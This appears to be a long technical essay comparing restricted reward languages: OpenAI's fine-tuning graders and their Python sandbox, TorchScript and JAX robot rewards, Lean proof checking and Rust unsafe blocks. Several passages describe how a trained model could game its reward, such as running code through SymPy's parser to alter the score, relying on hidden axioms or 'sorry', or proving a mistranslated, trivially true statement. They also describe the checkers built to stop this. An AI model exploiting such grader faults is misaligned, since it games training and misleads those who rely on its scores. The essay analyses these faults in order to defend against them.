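In Python, 1 equals 1.0, and this comparison also ignores spacing and the order of the arguments. But `true` also equals 1, so a dose of `true` would pass where 1 was expected. OpenAI's other suggestion is to use a score model to check whether the arguments mean the same thing.

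A built-in check that compares two JSON values would have solved the problem inside the core, so the customer who switches to Python here doesn't need a general-purpose language.

The molecules in OpenAI's original example are harder to check. The tool takes a molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes chemical structures as text, and one molecule can have many spellings. Ethanol, for example, is both `CCO` and `OCC`. A large molecule has too many spellings to list, but RDKit, a chemistry library that Python graders can use, converts them all to a standard form. The other available packages include SymPy for algebra, sqlparse for database queries and ast-grep for program code. Each package suggests a fixed check that the core could have included.

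### Containing code and analysing it

OpenAI runs Python graders in a sandbox with these limits:

- 256 kB of code
- no network access
- 2 minutes per run
- 2 GB of memory and 1 GB of disk space
- 2 processor cores
- 16 outside packages, in fixed versions

The limits prevent a grader from sending a customer's data to another server or holding up training for hours. If the grader crashes, the answer gets a 0. The limits still leave plenty of room for complicated logic, since 256 kB is more than 6,000 lines of 40 characters.

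But these limits don't help anyone find out which answers score well. A grader could compute the SHA-256 hash of an answer, a scrambled fingerprint of its text, and give 1 if the hash starts with eight zeros. This takes about three lines of Python and runs almost instantly. However, the only known way to find an answer that scores 1 is trial and error, which takes about four billion attempts on average. Nobody would train a model on this reward, but it shows that code can be short, fast and contained but still impractical to analyse.

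More realistically, a customer might pass a model's answers to SymPy's text parser, which runs the text as Python code. This would let the model run code inside the grader. SymPy's developers warn against using the parser on untrusted input. The sandbox keeps the model's code off the network, but the code runs in the same program that calculates the score and might be able to change the score.

Restricting the core to fixed checks makes it both analyzable and safe to run. It hardly needs a sandbox, because a string check cannot open a file or a network connection.

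The sandbox accidentally keeps some logic in the core, because a Python grader without network access can't call a language model. A customer who wants both a unit test and grading by a model therefore has to write two graders and combine them in the formula, where a tool can at least read how much each one counts.

### Counting the Python graders

*Alpha*, part of OpenAI's technical reference, defines a grader as one of five named kinds of object. Every Python grader carries the label `"type": "python"` and includes its full source code. With a simple search for that label, OpenAI could list every training job that used a Python grader, and a customer could do the same for its own jobs.

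The format also provides a rough measure of leakage. OpenAI specifies that testing a grader returns a separate score for each part. In a formula such as `0.2 * format + 0.8 * code`, where `code` is a Python grader that returns between 0 and 1, general-purpose code controls 80 percent of the possible score. A customer can also skip the formula and put everything into one Python grader, which makes leakage total, as with a single-state reward machine.

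Being able to list the Python graders doesn't guarantee that anyone reads them. OpenAI's guide describes automated safety screening of the training data at the start of each job, but no comparable review of grader code. The format also doesn't prompt customers to explain why a fixed check wasn't enough, which would have been an easy way to learn what to add to the core.

Even the core was checked less thoroughly than it could have been. Microsoft (2026), which offers the same kinds of grader on Azure, warns that if a grader refers to `item.capital` but the value is named `reference_answer` in the data, the job will "fail silently or score incorrectly". A program could catch this before training by checking that every name in double braces appears in every row of data. In Python the same check is only partly possible, because code can build a name while it runs. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* lists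 error flags for a formula that doesn't parse and for an invalid variable, so test runs did catch some mistakes in the core. For Python graders, the flags cover crashes and server faults.

Neither company appears to have published how many customers used each type, although the labels would make this easy to calculate. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* describes eight projects by early customers, including medical coding, tax analysis and chip design, and includes a "Grader code" section for three of them. OpenAI picked these projects to advertise the service, so they don't indicate what a typical customer did.

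Microsoft tells customers to use the simplest grader that works, and to prefer a string match to Python when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter. But OpenAI recommends a score that rises gradually as answers improve, because it gives the training algorithm more to learn from. A single string check can't produce such a score, so a customer who follows OpenAI's advice has to combine several checks, accept the flaws of text similarity, or leave the core.

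### Python from the start, remote servers later

In the December 2024 video, OpenAI's presenters said they thought the graders it supplied covered most of what customers might want. They added that customers would eventually be able to define their own, perhaps by uploading a Python file. Only selected organisations could use the service then.

OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the public launch to May 7, 2025. The documentation labels the Python option's set of packages "2025-05-08", and a customer mentions the option in the discussion under the launch announcement, so it was available at launch or within days. OpenAI had therefore planned the Python option before the public had a chance to find the fixed checks too limited.

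The same customer also wanted to use their existing deep-learning models as graders. In the exchange with Sharma in *Fine-tuning updates*, the customer explains that these models run on a separate server that the sandbox can't reach. Sharma replied that OpenAI didn't yet support outside graders but would consider them. The request clearly came from need rather than habit, since no fixed check or installed package could replace a model that the customer had trained.

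OpenAI had such a feature in beta by the time of a conference talk later that year. According to AI Engineer, the service sends each completed attempt to a web address that the customer controls, and the customer's server returns the reward. The request may have had nothing to do with the feature, since the beta was for agents that use tools, which also have to reach the customer's servers during training.

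Azure went through the same stages a little later:

- **July 2025:** Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)* lists string checks, text similarity and model graders, but no Python. Multigraders can combine only string checks and text similarity.
- **August 1:** Python graders enter public preview for evaluations, which measure a model without training it, as Lee (2025), in *What’s New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning*, announces.
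- **August 28:** Multigraders can now include model graders. The list of graders for training in Muralidharan (2025), in *What’s New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning*, still doesn't mention Python.
- **September 10:** The service leaves preview, and customers can use Python graders in training, according to Muralidharan (2025), in *o4-mini Reinforcement Fine-tuning (RFT) Now Generally Available on Azure AI Foundry*.
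- **May 2026:** Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists both Python graders and endpoint graders, which call a remote server. Endpoint graders are in private preview, and Microsoft hasn't published their interface.

Azure was probably catching up with a feature that OpenAI already had, since it sells access to OpenAI's models and copied OpenAI's grader format. The two cases are therefore probably not separate examples of a restricted language giving way to demand. Neither company seems to have sold the finished service without Python, so customers never had to decide whether that version was worth paying for.

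The remote grader is much less restricted than the Python one. A Python grader's source code is part of the specification, so a reviewer can read what will run. With a remote grader, the reviewer can see that an outside server computes the reward, but not how. The customer can change the server's code during a training run without changing the specification. The sandbox's limits don't apply either, because the code runs on the customer's machines.

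Microsoft nevertheless groups endpoint graders with string checks and Python as deterministic, meaning that the same answer always gets the same score. An endpoint grader is deterministic only if the customer writes the server that way. The server could instead pass the answer to a language model or query a database that changes every day.

### The 2026 wind-down

OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning platform a year after the launch, on a schedule published in its *Deprecations*. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never used fine-tuning. From July 2, it also excluded those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027.

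OpenAI is retiring its evaluation platform, including its graders, on a separate schedule, which it announced on June 3. A November version of the schedule lists the platform as read-only and due to close on November 30. OpenAI directs the platform's users to Promptfoo, another evaluation tool. The closing date has passed, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have separately confirmed the closure.

Reinforcement fine-tuning probably ended in practice before January. The public service supported only one model, o4-mini, and OpenAI had scheduled that model and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on October 23. By November, they were no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. Unlike Bonsai's customers, OpenAI's couldn't keep what they had trained, because their models ran only on OpenAI's servers.

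All of this is weak evidence about the grader language. OpenAI closed the entire fine-tuning platform, including supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers and uses no grader. It removed the Python grader along with the fixed checks, so the closure isn't evidence for one over the other. In the same weeks, OpenAI announced the end of Agent Builder, a visual tool for designing agents, and of a feature for storing prompts.

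OpenAI hasn't cited graders as a reason for winding down its fine-tuning platform. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on the company's forum, one user guesses that the company was short of computing power, which could well be true.

In May 2026, the month OpenAI's wind-down began, Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from private preview to general availability for approved customers. Microsoft's string checks look the same as OpenAI's, and its formulas have the same operators and the same eight functions.

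Customers who have to leave can therefore move their graders more easily than Bonsai's customers could move their Inkling goals. A fixed check should need few changes to run on Azure. Anyone could also rebuild most of the core from string comparisons, open-source similarity metrics and a small calculator, which would be far easier than rebuilding Inkling's compiler. The Python graders are about as portable, since each is a function that takes two dictionaries and returns a number, and a few lines of code would adapt it to verifiers or verl.

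## TorchScript and JAX: restricted Python in exchange for speed

OpenAI's customers could switch to Python when the fixed checks weren't enough. Robotics researchers had Python from the start, but many have agreed to write their rewards in only part of it, for speed rather than for proofs. A reward function that follows a few rules can run on a graphics processor alongside the simulated robots, and training then takes minutes instead of days.

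### Thousands of robots at once

A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it performs the same operation on many numbers. Simulators therefore run thousands of copies of a robot and store their states in arrays. With 4,096 copies, the distances from each gripper to its button form one array, and a single instruction can square them all.

In older systems, the main processor (CPU) simulated the robots and calculated their rewards, while the GPU trained the neural network. The paper *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) describes an intermediate stage in which the GPU ran the physics, but software copied the results to the CPU to calculate rewards and then copied the rewards back. NVIDIA's Isaac Gym simulator avoids this copying by keeping the physics, rewards and learning on the GPU.

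The reward function therefore has to take in whole arrays, do arithmetic on them, and return one number per robot. An ordinary if-statement doesn't work, because the condition `distance < 0.05` now has 4,096 values and Python can follow only one branch. The usual workaround is to compute both results for every robot and select one, as in `where(distance < 0.05, 1.0, 0.0)`.

A researcher can write a Python loop that scores one robot at a time, but it would be very slow. According to the *Warp Environment Migration Guide* for Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's successor to Isaac Gym, launching a GPU operation normally takes 20 to 200 microseconds of CPU time. With 4,096 robots and five operations per robot, the launches alone would take at least 4,096 × 5 × 20 microseconds, or about 0.4 seconds. Isaac Lab's *Warp Experimental Environments* gives about 8 milliseconds for a complete step of a simple task, so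 the loop would make each step take about 50 times as long. Running the five operations on whole arrays instead would add as little as 0.1 milliseconds of launch time.

### TorchScript in Isaac Gym and Eureka

Isaac Gym's users write this array arithmetic with PyTorch, a Python library that normally runs one operation at a time. A compiler given the whole function can produce faster code by merging several operations into one. To do this, it needs a graph that lists the operations and shows which results each one uses.

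TorchScript, which dates from 2018, gets this graph by reading the source code. A programmer puts `@torch.jit.script` above a function, and the compiler translates it. Every variable must have a fixed type, and the compiler rejects the whole function if it uses even one Python feature that the compiler doesn't support.

Makoviychuk and colleagues recommend TorchScript for speeding up users' Python functions. *From IsaacGymEnvs*, a guide to moving tasks to the newer Isaac Lab, confirms that these functions included reward functions. In both systems, users can compile a reward calculation by adding the same line.

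The language model in *Eureka* (2023) had to follow these rules too. Its prompt requires code that is compatible with `@torch.jit.script`, which is added above the reward function. The model has to use PyTorch's arrays instead of those from NumPy, another Python library, and it can't add inputs that the environment doesn't provide. Eureka's rewards, which mostly beat expert-written ones, were therefore written in restricted Python.

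Language to Rewards, which uses a fixed menu of reward terms, did considerably worse in the same paper's tests, and the paper attributes this to the method's lack of expressivity. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Eureka's own researchers had to write the menus. Still, TorchScript lets people invent new formulas, which a fixed menu doesn't allow.

TorchScript code in Rofunc, a robot-learning library, shows how programmers handle conditions. One function converts a rotation into an axis and an angle, which means dividing by a number close to zero when the rotation is tiny. The code does the division for every robot, marks the robots whose rotation is large enough, and replaces the other results with default values.

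### Compilation that falls back to Python

TorchScript suited short reward functions better than large neural networks. In *PyTorch 2*, Ansel, Yang and colleagues (2024) repeat anecdotes of people spending weeks or months adapting a large model to TorchScript. They present a more flexible alternative, `torch.compile`, officially released in March 2023.

This compiler works on a program as it runs. It collects array operations into a graph until it reaches something it can't handle, such as a call to an outside library. It then compiles the graph, lets ordinary Python run the unsupported part, and starts a new graph afterwards. This interruption is called a graph break.

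Ansel and colleagues tried both compilers on three collections of neural networks:

| Collection | Models | TorchScript works | `torch.compile` works | Works without a graph break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchBench (varied open-source projects) | 80 | 36 (45%) | 74 (93%) | 52 (65%) |
| HuggingFace (transformer models) | 46 | 0 (0%) | 46 (100%) | 41 (89%) |
| TIMM (vision models) | 62 | 61 (98%) | 62 (100%) | 62 (100%) |

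TorchScript failed on every HuggingFace model because they all return results in a container type it doesn't support. It worked on nearly all of TIMM because TIMM's maintainers use TorchScript themselves and had adapted their models. How much a restricted language covers can therefore depend heavily on whether people had a reason to write for it. None of these programs is a reward function, but the TIMM figure is probably the best guide to Isaac Gym's rewards, which are short and which people could write with TorchScript in mind.

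The last column matters most for analysis, because a tool can't examine a whole reward if part of it is missing from the graph. A graph break is an escape hatch that causes no error by default, so a user may notice only that the program is slower. But PyTorch can list the breaks on request, and setting `fullgraph=True` turns them into errors, which restores the old restriction for anyone who wants it.

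On average, compiled programs ran 2.27 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch when running a trained model and 1.41 times as fast when training one. Since people could get this speed without rewriting their code, they had much less reason to accept TorchScript's restrictions.

PyTorch's documentation page *TorchScript* has listed the language as deprecated since at least July 2025, and now recommends `torch.export`, which requires a complete graph. Other projects have started to move away from TorchScript, including DeepSpeed, a library for training large models (*Replace torch.jit.script with torch.compile*). Isaac Gym itself is deprecated. TorchScript is optional in Isaac Lab, and the reward term in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab tutorial *Analyzing the Code* is a plain PyTorch function.

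In an earlier case of the same thing, TensorFlow and several other libraries originally made users build a graph before running anything. Ansel and colleagues report that such libraries switched to running code line by line because users, especially researchers, overwhelmingly preferred it.

### An if-statement in JAX

JAX, an array library from Google, had strict rules from the beginning. Ansel and colleagues point out that this made its compiler simpler, because people wrote their JAX programs to fit the rules. PyTorch had to handle a large body of code written without compilation in mind. A new reward language would be in JAX's position if it applied only to new rewards, and in PyTorch's if it had to accept the thousands of existing environments.

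JAX builds its graph by tracing. It runs the Python function once with placeholders, which have a shape and a type but no values, and records every operation on them. It then compiles the recording and reuses the compiled code for later calls.

The following reward is a simplified version of one in Isaac Lab's guide, for a task where a cart has to balance a pole. It gives −2 if the cart is more than 3 metres from the centre, and otherwise 1 minus the square of the pole's angle in radians.

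```python
def reward(angle, cart):
    if abs(cart) > 3.0:
        return -2.0
    return 1.0 - angle ** 2
```

JAX can't compile this. At the if-statement, Python needs to know whether the cart is out of bounds, but the placeholder has no value, so JAX reports an error. This version works:

```python
import jax
import jax.numpy as jnp

def reward(angle, cart):
    out = jnp.abs(cart) > 3.0
    return jnp.where(out, -2.0, 1.0 - angle ** 2)

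reward_all = jax.jit(jax.vmap(reward))
```

In the last line, `vmap` turns a function for one robot into a function for an array of robots, and `jit` compiles it.

JAX also expects functions to be pure, which means that the result depends only on the inputs and that the function changes nothing else. The Python function for the A-B-C-D task breaks this rule because it keeps its counter in a global variable. A pure version has to take the counter as an input and return its new value. With A to D numbered from 0 to 3, it looks like this:

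```python
def reward(place, done):
    hit = place == done
    new = jnp.where(hit, (done + 1) % 4, done)
    return jnp.where(hit & (new == 0), 1.0, 0.0), new
```

This is practically a reward machine, with `place` as the event and `done` as the state. A tool could start with the counter at 0, try all four places in every state it reaches, and recover the whole machine in 16 calls. It could then run the loop search from the A-B example. With the global variable, the tool would first have to work out which variables elsewhere in the program can affect the reward.

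JAX has an escape hatch, `pure_callback`, which runs ordinary Python in the middle of compiled code. It appears by name in the graph, which makes it a marked extension point. It is slow on a GPU because the data has to move to the CPU and back, so people have a reason to use it sparingly.

### How much faster

Makoviychuk and colleagues report that Isaac Gym trains robots 100 to 1,000 times as fast as systems that simulate them on a CPU. OpenAI had spent 30 hours training a robot hand to turn a cube, using 6,144 CPU cores and eight GPUs. Isaac Gym achieved similar performance in about an hour on one newer GPU. For a version of the controller with memory, the time fell from 17 hours to about 6.

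Brax, a physics engine written in JAX, took a similar approach, and according to *MO-Playground* (2026), MuJoCo Playground builds on Brax. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground within five minutes on two consumer graphics cards. Training each of three humanoid robots took less than 15 or 30 minutes, depending on the model. All of these controllers then worked on real robots, the four-legged robot's after further training on rough terrain.

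These gains come from moving everything to the GPU, and neither paper measures how much the restrictions on rewards contributed. But computing rewards on the CPU would have meant copying data between the CPU and GPU again, so some restriction was necessary.

According to Zakka and colleagues, speed matters so much because every attempt at a reward requires a training run. A researcher can't finish a ten-hour run in a working day, but can fit in nearly 50 ten-minute runs. Faster training immediately helps anyone who designs rewards by trial and error, whereas reward machines speed up learning only when the task has several stages.

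Fast training also makes analysis less valuable. When a run takes ten minutes, a researcher can find the A-B loop by watching the robot go back and forth. Analysis is still better for finding faults that are hard to see, such as those in the driving papers' collision penalties.

### Looser rules, then stricter ones

JAX's rules also slowed the simulator. In MuJoCo Playground, compiling a task takes one to three minutes. JAX requires the size of every array to be fixed in advance, so the time spent on contacts grows with the number of possible contacts rather than actual ones. Zakka and colleagues were already working on moving to more flexible software such as Warp, NVIDIA's system for writing GPU programs in Python.

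*mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later framework from some of the same researchers that uses Warp. The framework records the GPU operations of a physics step once and replays them, but users write rewards in ordinary PyTorch. A reward term can even be an object that stores state between steps. Once the physics could run fast without JAX, these researchers no longer required pure reward functions.

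Practitioners did adopt a different kind of structure, provided by Isaac Lab, because environments without it had been harder to maintain and extend. In this structure, a reward is a list of named terms with weights, similar to OpenAI's multigraders. A tool can read the names and weights, but each term can contain any Python code.

Meanwhile, Isaac Lab is testing stricter rules. Isaac Lab 3.0 Beta is moving its low-level code from PyTorch to Warp, and an experimental version also requires rewards in Warp. The system can then record nearly the whole step, including the reward, and replay it with a single launch. The table gives the time per step with 4,096 simulated robots and the same physics engine:

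| Task | PyTorch | Warp | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 8.0 ms | 3.6 ms | 54% |
| Humanoid running | 17.7 ms | 12.5 ms | 29% |
| Unitree G1 humanoid walking | 34.5 ms | 27.3 ms | 21% |
| Robot hand turning a cube | 83.0 ms | 74.6 ms | 10% |

This comes closer to measuring the value of a restriction, although it also includes savings from observations, actions and resets. The gains are smallest on tasks with demanding physics, which are often the ones where researchers most want to save time.

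Users have to write more code in Warp. A term that squares the robot's vertical speed takes one line in PyTorch, but in Warp it takes one function for the calculation and another to launch it. The calculation can contain an if-statement because it handles one robot at a time, but the Python code around it can't branch on GPU data or create new arrays during a step. Isaac Lab offers 16 ready-made reward terms in Warp, and users have to write any others themselves. It is too early to know how many researchers will accept this for a saving of 10 to 54 percent.

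Faster reward code would help people who train language models much less. Most of their time goes into generating answers, running tests and calling judge models, so compiling the few lines of Python around those calls would save almost no time. Their graders also need parsers and files, which don't fit into an array computation. Robot rewards are mostly weighted sums, so they nearly fit the restrictions already. The fact that robotics researchers accepted these restrictions is therefore weak evidence that anyone would accept a language that excluded rewards they write.

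### What the graph could show

TorchScript and JAX were built for speed, and a reward that meets their rules can still be impossible to analyse in practice. Both allow loops that continue until the data meets some condition. Fixed array sizes limit a JAX function's memory, but even ten 32-bit numbers have 2³²⁰ possible combinations, which is too many to check. An image classifier is also a pure array computation, so a faulty classifier that a robot uses to detect coffee could follow every rule.

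The graph is still much easier for a tool to analyze than arbitrary Python. For the pole reward, it contains only five operations: an absolute value, a comparison, a square, a subtraction and a selection. A tool can trace the graph back from the result to list everything the reward depends on, here the angle and the cart's position. If the same check showed that a walking reward ignores which way the robot faces, its designer might think of the backwards hop before training.

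A tool could also apply interval analysis to each operation in turn. Suppose the episode ends if the pole tips past horizontal, so the angle stays within 1.57 radians of upright. The square of the angle is at most 2.47, so the reward while the cart is on the track lies between −1.47 and 1. The reward is negative when the pole leans by more than one radian, about 57 degrees.

The agent might therefore do better by ending the episode on purpose. Driving off the track brings a single penalty of 2, while two steps with the pole nearly horizontal can bring a larger total penalty. This is probably a false alarm, because a pole leaning that far is about to fall anyway. But Bonsai's compiler had to prevent the same kind of fault, and the tool flagged it here without a training run.

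JAX can automatically calculate derivatives, which show how much a small change in each input would raise or lower the reward. Other questions get harder to answer as the arithmetic gets more complex. A solver can check whether two rewards are always equal if they use only linear arithmetic, as the guards in symbolic reward machines do. Multiplying variables together makes this check much slower, and with sines there may be no guarantee of an answer.

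In a JAX simulator, the physics is also written in JAX, so one graph can contain both the robot's movements and its reward. This graph could supply the travel times that the loop search lacked. However, interval analysis becomes less precise with every simulated step, and after several hundred steps the bounds would probably be too wide to use.

Much of the technology for these checks already exists. PyTorch's compiler analyses captured code by temporarily replacing each operation with one that records information, such as which memory the operation uses. Replacing each operation with its interval version instead would give the bounds for the pole reward. The jax_verify library does this kind of calculation for neural networks.

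It is unclear whether anyone has built such a tool for rewards. The checks in mjlab log each reward term's total and report any term that produces an invalid number. They run during training, so they can't warn about behaviour the robots haven't tried yet.

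## Lean axioms and Rust unsafe blocks: exceptions that are marked and audited

JAX's `pure_callback` marks where ordinary Python enters a compiled function, but someone still has to check what that Python does. Lean and Rust have a longer record of marking and reviewing exceptions. Lean is a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and AI companies use it to reward language models. Rust is a general-purpose language whose compiler rules out most memory errors, except in code that programmers label `unsafe`.

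### Rewarding proofs

Lean is probably the closest thing in wide use to a restricted reward language. The model is given a theorem stated in Lean and has to prove it. The reward depends on whether a small program called the kernel accepts the proof. In *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), the model gets 1 if Lean verifies the proof and −1 otherwise.

The check works as follows:

1. The model writes a proof, usually as a series of tactics. These are small programs that simplify an equation, say, or split a problem into cases.
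2. Lean runs the tactics, which produce a proof term, a complete record of every step in the argument.
3. The kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules and confirms that the steps add up to a proof of the theorem.

Nobody has to trust the model or the tactics, because a mistake in either normally leads to a proof term that the kernel rejects. Similarly, anyone can confirm that 8,051 = 83 × 97 by multiplying, without knowing how someone found the factors.

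No algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists, but checking a finished proof is usually quick. If Lean's kernel is correct, then whatever the model writes, a reward of 1 means that the theorem follows from the axioms, which is more than any set of unit tests could show.

Several companies have trained models this way. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* presents AlphaProof, which learned from millions of problems that software had translated into Lean. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Newer systems are often tested on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from a competition for North American undergraduates. The Chinese company Meituan's model solved 41.5 percent of them with up to 220 attempts per problem, according to *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026). Four months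 later, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reported 587 solutions, or 87 percent, at about $4 per problem.

A strong general model may no longer need special training for these problems. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports solving 669 of them with an off-the-shelf model and a good search program. The same system proved only 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements about translated Rust programs, though some of the rest may be false.

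The main obstacle to using Lean more widely is that most tasks don't come with a theorem statement. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) applies Lean-based rewards to software engineering and terminal tasks, but its guarantees depend on someone first setting explicit limits on what the agent may do.

### Axioms, placeholders and compiled evaluation

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add one, even if it is false. Lean tracks which axioms each proof depends on so that people can audit them, as *Axioms* in The Lean Language Reference explains.

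Two other shortcuts appear in the same record. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a proof that someone intends to write later, and Lean treats it as an axiom called `sorryAx`. Compiled evaluation runs a calculation as compiled code instead of having the kernel work through it step by step. This can be much faster, but the proof then also depends on the compiler and any library code the calculation uses.

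The command `#print axioms` lists everything that a proof takes for granted. In this example, the comments show its output:

```lean
theorem fine : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
theorem unfinished : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem reused : 5 = 2 + 2 := unfinished.symm
axiom anything : False
theorem assumed : 2 + 2 = 5 := anything.elim

#print axioms fine        -- does not depend on any axioms
#print axioms unfinished  -- depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
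#print axioms reused      -- depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
#print axioms assumed     -- depends on axioms: [anything]
```

The proof of `reused` doesn't contain `sorry`. It only reverses `unfinished`, and Lean's editor would show the usual check marks next to it. The command still reports `sorryAx` because it traces every theorem the proof relies on.

Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, so a training pipeline can accept those and reject everything else. In outline:

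```python
allowed = {"propext", "Classical.choice", "Quot.sound"}
ok = kernel_accepts and same_statement and axioms <= allowed
reward = 1 if ok else -1
```

Here `<=` tests whether every axiom in the proof is on the allowed list. `fine` would get 1 and the other three theorems −1.

Reservoir's *SafeVerify* documents a tool that applies this rule. The tool takes a file of required statements and a file of submitted proofs, runs both through the kernel again, checks that the statements match, and rejects any axiom outside the three. Mistral uses its own version of the tool to check proofs from agents that can edit files and run commands.

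Lean now also records compiled evaluation in more detail. All uses once appeared as a single shared axiom. Since version 4.29, according to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, each calculation has had its own axiom, so a reviewer can see exactly which calculations a proof depends on.

A list doesn't stop anyone unless a person or a program acts on it. Morrison explains in a forum discussion that Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, doesn't allow compiled evaluation (Böving and Morrison (2025)). But Kudryashov believed that Mathlib's automatic checks didn't cover axioms (Wieser, Kudryashov and Rute (2025)). OpenAI's Python graders were similarly easy to list but had no published review procedure.

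### Faults around the kernel

Models in training have earned rewards through faults in the checking setup. Meituan's team found that complete, valid Lean code didn't always prove the theorem in the task. The team added a check that parses the submission and strictly compares its structure with the original statement. The kernel had worked correctly, but it doesn't check whether the theorem proved is the one in the task.

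Rute (2025) proposed that everyone who trains provers should share a standard checker for axioms and statements. Lean's `comparator` tool now does this checking. It builds the submission in a sandbox, exports the proof term, and checks the term outside the sandbox, where the submitted code can't interfere. In its strictest mode, several independently written kernels must accept the proof. Lean's public leaderboard uses `comparator` to accept solutions automatically.

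The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator for any proof that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. This is a sensible default for training because, while a mathematician who takes a shortcut usually wants to know about it, a training algorithm reinforces any shortcut that is rewarded.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

All these checks take the theorem statement as given. Suppose someone wants a model to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The first version below is correct. The second replaces one "and" with "implies":

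```lean
∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n →
  ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q = n

∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n →
  ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q → p + q = n
```

The second requires only two numbers that add up to n *if* both are prime. Choosing p = 4 satisfies this because 4 isn't prime, so the condition never applies. A model could prove this in a line or two, without suspicious axioms, and get the full reward.

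Translating a problem into Lean therefore plays the same role as a reward machine's labelling function, since it happens outside the core but affects what the reward means. Meituan's team found that automatic translation occasionally changed a problem's meaning, so it uses a language model to compare each translation with the original and discards those that don't match. The reward then depends on a language model's judgement as well as the kernel's mechanical check.

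It is unclear how often wrong translations get through, because measured rates are hard to find. At the scale of AlphaProof's training, even a 1 percent error rate would mean tens of thousands of wrong statements. A Mistral experiment gives a rough idea of how hard it is to write the right statement. Its model read code from 57 software projects, inferred what the code was supposed to do, and wrote properties the code should satisfy. Of the 47 properties the code violated, only 11 pointed to real bugs. Mistral doesn't explain the other 36. Many may have been wrong guesses about what the programmer wanted, but the translation from Rust to Lean could also have been at fault. The figure leaves out the properties the model proved, so it isn't an error rate for statements in general.

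A wrong statement does limited damage when the purpose is to teach a model mathematics, since proving a slightly different theorem is still practice. If the statement is trivial, the model learns little. A wrong statement does more damage when the proof is supposed to show that a program is safe. The Dafny tasks in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, whose specifications contained the answer, had the same weakness.

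### What Rust's `unsafe` marks

Lean pipelines can reject almost every exception because proofs rarely need one. A reward language that relies on Python detectors has to allow more of them, so Rust is a better model for handling exceptions.

In C and C++, a program can read memory that it has already released or write past the end of a list, and attackers exploit such mistakes. Rust's compiler rejects programs that might do this. But it also rejects some correct programs, and it can't check code written in other languages. For these cases, a programmer can open an `unsafe` block, which allows a few extra operations, such as calling a C function. This function returns the first number in a list:

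```rust
fn first(xs: &[i32]) -> Option<i32> {
    if xs.is_empty() {
        return None;
    }
    Some(unsafe { *xs.get_unchecked(0) })
}
```

`get_unchecked` skips the usual test that the position exists. It is safe here because the function returns early if the list is empty. Other programmers can call `first` without writing `unsafe` or knowing that it contains an unsafe block.

If someone deletes the `if`, the function can read memory that doesn't belong to the list. The mistake would then be outside the marked block. Reviewers therefore have to read the code around an unsafe block too, although the mark shows them where to start.

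### How many packages use it

*How Do Programmers Use Unsafe Rust?* (Astrauskas, Matheja and colleagues) analysed 31,867 public Rust packages (crates) in January 2020. It tested three principles the Rust community recommends: use unsafe code sparingly, keep it simple, and hide it behind a safe interface.

The results for the first principle were mixed. Unsafe features appeared in 23.6 percent of crates, and in 92.3 percent of all crates, unsafe code made up at most a tenth of the total. But in about a quarter of the crates that had unsafe statements, those statements made up at least 20 percent of the total. The results supported the second principle, since most unsafe blocks were about as long as two or three lines of ordinary code.

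For the third, Astrauskas and colleagues looked at which unsafe functions other code could call, and found that 88 percent were public. This result is better than it looks, because most of the public functions came from crates that exist to give direct access to a C library or to hardware, where hiding them would make little sense. Calling other languages was also by far the most common reason for using unsafe code.

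The share of crates with unsafe code seems to be falling. *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (2020) found 29 percent in 2018 data, and the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* found 19 percent in May 2024. The methods differ, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the number of crates with unsafe code grew from 7,507 in the 2020 study to 24,362 in 2024. Reviewers' workload depends on that number, so it more than tripled.

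Like `sorry`, an unsafe block can affect everything that depends on it. The Rust Foundation found that 34 percent of crates directly call another crate that uses `unsafe`.

*A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (McCormack, Dougan and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 160 Rust developers, and their reasons for using unsafe code help to separate need from convenience. Seventy-seven percent had used it because they knew of no safe alternative, 47 percent because it was faster or used less memory, and 18 percent because it was easier (they could give more than one reason). Fewer than half of those who cited speed or memory measured the difference most of the time, so some probably thought they needed unsafe code for performance when they didn't. Still, having to mark unsafe code seems to discourage casual use. Nobody has comparable figures for why people write rewards in Python,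 because Python doesn't require them to mark anything.

### One near miss in five million lines

Google's Android team provides the best evidence that a language with marked exceptions can prevent faults on a large scale. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. The team had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in around 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code.

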